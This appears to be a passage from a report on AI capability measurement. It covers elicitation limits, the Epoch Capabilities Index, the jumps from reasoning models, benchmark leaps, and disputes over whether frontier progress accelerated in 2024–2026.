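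The number of attempts is one limit on what a test can rule out. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each condition, which is more than many evaluations do. But a model with a 45% chance of success on each independent attempt will fail all five about 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence takes about 60 consecutive failures, and ruling out one above 1% takes about 300. These results would apply only to the prompts tested, and rarer behaviour needs the forecasting methods described earlier.

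If a model's score is still rising at the token limit, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when, at the rate seen near the limit, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all ten models tested on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, while all six models tested on HealthBench had levelled off within the usual budget. A failure after the score has levelled off is stronger evidence of a real limit, but only for that way of using the tokens. HealthBench scores barely rose with a higher token limit, but rose by 14 points when models could submit several answers.

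Testers can also check whether their elicitation works by applying it to a model known to have the ability. If that model fails too, the test is at fault. Fine-tuning on examples of the task is another check, because it can overcome an unfamiliar format or a badly worded prompt. A model that still fails after serious fine-tuning, with good tools and a flat curve, probably lacks the ability for now, although a later harness could still show that it had it.

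The more others are likely to spend looking for a capability, the more effort testers need to make to show convincingly that a model lacks it. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. A developer who stops at 2.5 million tokens has tested less than an ordinary user could afford to try.

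## The record of frontier systems since 2024

On some tests, the best released models have gone from almost no correct answers to nearly full marks within months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose much more steadily over the same period, apart from two large steps in late 2024.

### How the index combines tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the index from nearly 40 benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. A typical formula of this kind is

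score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise. Epoch estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Combining tests smooths the record in two ways. First, the formula corrects for the fact that scores rise fastest in the middle of a test's range, even when capability rises evenly. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a is 0.3, models at 145, 150, 155, 160 and 165 would score 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. Second, an unusually large gain on one test has little effect on an estimate based on many others, just as a rare skill barely changes a language model's average loss. The index can therefore show a jump across many abilities but may miss a jump in one.

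Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis objects that the spacing comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The choice of units affects what looks sudden. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a five-point gain would add one hour to a one-hour horizon and eight hours to an eight-hour horizon.

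### The two largest steps

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. A later Epoch AI table gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length before answering. For models without such training, it gives 6 points a year.

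The gains between successive records in that table are uneven. The four records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added between 0.3 and 1.2 points each. In September 2024, o1-mini raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6, a gain of 6.6 points, and o1-preview reached 135.8 on the same day. Three months later, o1 added another 6.0 points, reaching 142.7. None of the next eleven records, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, added more than 3.2 points.

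Some of o1-mini's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be measurement error. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the gain might be as small as 3 points. But other developers saw similar gains when they introduced reasoning models. The last column of the table is again calculated by subtraction.

| Developer | Model without extended reasoning | Reasoning model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
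| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024: 129.1 | o1-preview: 135.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025: 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 | 5.7 |

The DeepSeek pair is the most informative, because DeepSeek trained R1 from the base version of V3. The two models have the same number of layers and parameters, so neither depth nor size can explain the gain. The two Qwen models are also the same size. The exception is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose "Thinking" version scored only 1.0 point higher, though both estimates are very uncertain.

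Reasoning models write more before they answer, so their higher scores may not come entirely from better parameters. The large jumps in scores in late 2024 came from a new training method and more computation at test time, so they are not evidence that a slightly larger network suddenly gained new abilities.

### A single step or a steeper slope

Even without those two steps, progress was faster after 2024. The record rose by about 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by about 13 points a year between o1 and Claude Fable 5.

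Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the measures had sped up, and two separate straight lines predicted them best. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the change in April 2024, five months before o1-mini. That date should be treated as approximate. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its method looks for a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration may be more continuous.

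The same question has come up about Anthropic's models. METR studied the company from the inside for 11 weeks and found, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI assistance with research.

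The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

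The rate of progress estimated from Epoch's public scores can depend heavily on one model. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it rose by about 16 points a year. Including Claude Fable 5, released 12 days after Opus 4.8, raises the second rate to 22. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

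The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025, so each company sped up once. Anthropic's acceleration might then be a delayed benefit of large-scale training for reasoning. Anthropic had already gained 7.5 points with a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, which complicates this explanation. But a first reasoning model and a large increase in that kind of training could have separate effects.

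The newest figures suggest that the record has risen even faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both models on November 9, and Globaia, which replots Epoch's data, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Since GPT-5 stays fixed at 150, the record rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. Fable 5's older score of 162.5 can't safely be compared with the 174, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models. GPT-4, for example, has a score of 126 in the earlier table and 122 in Globaia's copy. Globaia leaves open whether the rise in November was a one-off.

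### Sudden gains on single benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Between those scores, in June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

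The corrections can't account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% on the whole set would have scored less than 9% on the rest.

The climb appears fast but fairly regular in the intermediate scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives results for three models. The table compares them with values from the index formula. Fitting the formula to only the first and last rows gives a = 0.33 and D = 156.4. The calculation for July 2025 uses the record index score at the time.

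| Model | Index | Predicted score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | 147.5 | 5% (fitted) | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 11% | below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 68% | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 88% (fitted) | 88% |

On this curve, Astra's 97.6% corresponds to an index score about 5 points above Fable 5's, or four and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Astra came out three months after Fable 5, but one more wrong answer among the 43 problems would bring the estimate below three months, so its score isn't evidence of a jump. Some of this agreement is expected because FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks in the index. Still, a rise from 5% to 97.6% doesn't require a sudden change in general capability.

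Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games described earlier, are harder to reconcile with the index. The best model scored 0.50% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% on September 3. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, although their scores on Epoch's index are nearly equal, at 161.1 and 161.6. Opus 5 may have had a specific advantage at learning unfamiliar games, or the test's harness may have limited it less than it limited Sol.

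Scores on programming tests have also jumped suddenly. Mercor tested Claude Fable 5 before its release on APEX-SWE, its software engineering benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports the largest jump the company had recorded between consecutive frontier releases. Fable 5 scored 65.5%, while four earlier models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, each with an uncertainty of more than 6 points. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 was 4.7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, the best of the four, which is about four months of progress at the usual rate. Fable 5 raised the index's overall record by only 0.8 points because GPT-5.5 Pro was already close.

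### Counting steps and counting completed runs

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, has 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

The number of completed runs therefore stayed at zero for every earlier model, including one that was getting halfway. We can show how the two measures diverge by assuming that every step is equally difficult and that a run ends at the first failure.

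| Chance of success per step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% more than doubles the average number of steps completed, but a tester who counts only finished runs would probably still see none in ten attempts. Raising it from 95% to 98% adds 8 steps to the average and increases the share of finished runs from a fifth to a half.

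Real steps differ in difficulty. Under these assumptions, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about 21% of its runs, yet Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. At that rate, ten failures would happen about 9% of the time, so this could be bad luck, but some of the later steps may also have been especially hard. If so, Mythos Preview may have overcome a particular obstacle instead of improving equally at every step. A breakdown of where each run stopped would help tell which happened.

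The gain between the two Mythos checkpoints is also uncertain. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts and the later one in six, which are consistent with true success rates of 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, respectively. Because these ranges overlap, the later checkpoint may be no better at finishing the attack.

In May 2026, AISI reported that two models had exceeded its earlier trends in cyber ability, but cautioned against calling this a new trend. Two models released close together aren't enough to distinguish a one-off gain from permanently faster progress. After a one-off gain, later models would stay a fixed distance above the old trend line, whereas with faster progress the distance would grow with each release.

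### Forecasts against outcomes

Many forecasters expected slower progress. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that benchmark results had overtaken its experts' median forecasts, and concluded that the typical expert was substantially underestimating progress. METR's findings at Anthropic also surprised people who expected rapid progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. According to Globaia, three months before METR's estimate, even the most optimistic member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had given less than a 4% chance to a pace that fast.

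A forecast can be too low even when progress is steady. Someone who expected the index to keep rising by 8 points a year would be 12 points too low after two years if it rose steadily by 14 points a year. Progress was faster than the experts expected, but a sudden change is only one possible reason.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, sees the same record as progress close to trend. So does Naam (2026), who notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the index has risen steadily for years and that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding, which was about training computation alone.

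Naam mainly argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. By his calculations from company data, models complete 80% of real research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from the index and METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. He suggests one reason is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark.

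Success rates inside a company are hard to compare over time because researchers may give better models harder or vaguer work, which would hold the rate down. The gap between benchmarks and real work is good evidence that test scores don't directly measure usefulness, but it doesn't show whether those scores improved gradually. METR's time horizons, which many forecasts rely on, have become unstable for the newest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

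### What released models cannot separate

Developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose layer or parameter counts, and Epoch knows much less about the training computation of these models than of open ones. A new release may also combine a different network with new data, a new training method and a better harness. When its score rises, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

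Open models allow a cleaner comparison of size. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder models in six sizes, and Epoch's table includes all of them. The last column below divides each gain by the number of times the parameter count doubled.

| Parameters | Index | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87.3 | |
| 1.5 billion | 102.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 billion | 107.2 | 4.9 |
| 7 billion | 112.7 | 4.5 |
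| 14 billion | 116.1 | 3.3 |
| 32 billion | 119.2 | 2.6 |

Each doubling brought a smaller gain than the one before, with no sign of a jump. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.5 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter model, even though it has fewer layers (28 rather than 36). Sudden gains in individual skills could still be hidden in the index, and the scores of the smallest models are very uncertain. These models are also far below the frontier, so jumps at larger sizes remain possible.

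Inkling 2 Mini, a recent open model, increases depth in a different way. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of AI models, describes it as a looped transformer, a network that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. The model performs well for the number of parameters it uses, but measuring how much the added depth contributed would require testing versions that differ only in their number of loops.

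For some products, a benchmark score can combine answers from more than one model. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block certain requests, and a tester can have Claude Opus 4.8 answer those instead. Artificial Analysis reports that this happened on 9% of the questions in its test of factual knowledge. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone while others included refusals and substitutions, so their scores are not comparable.
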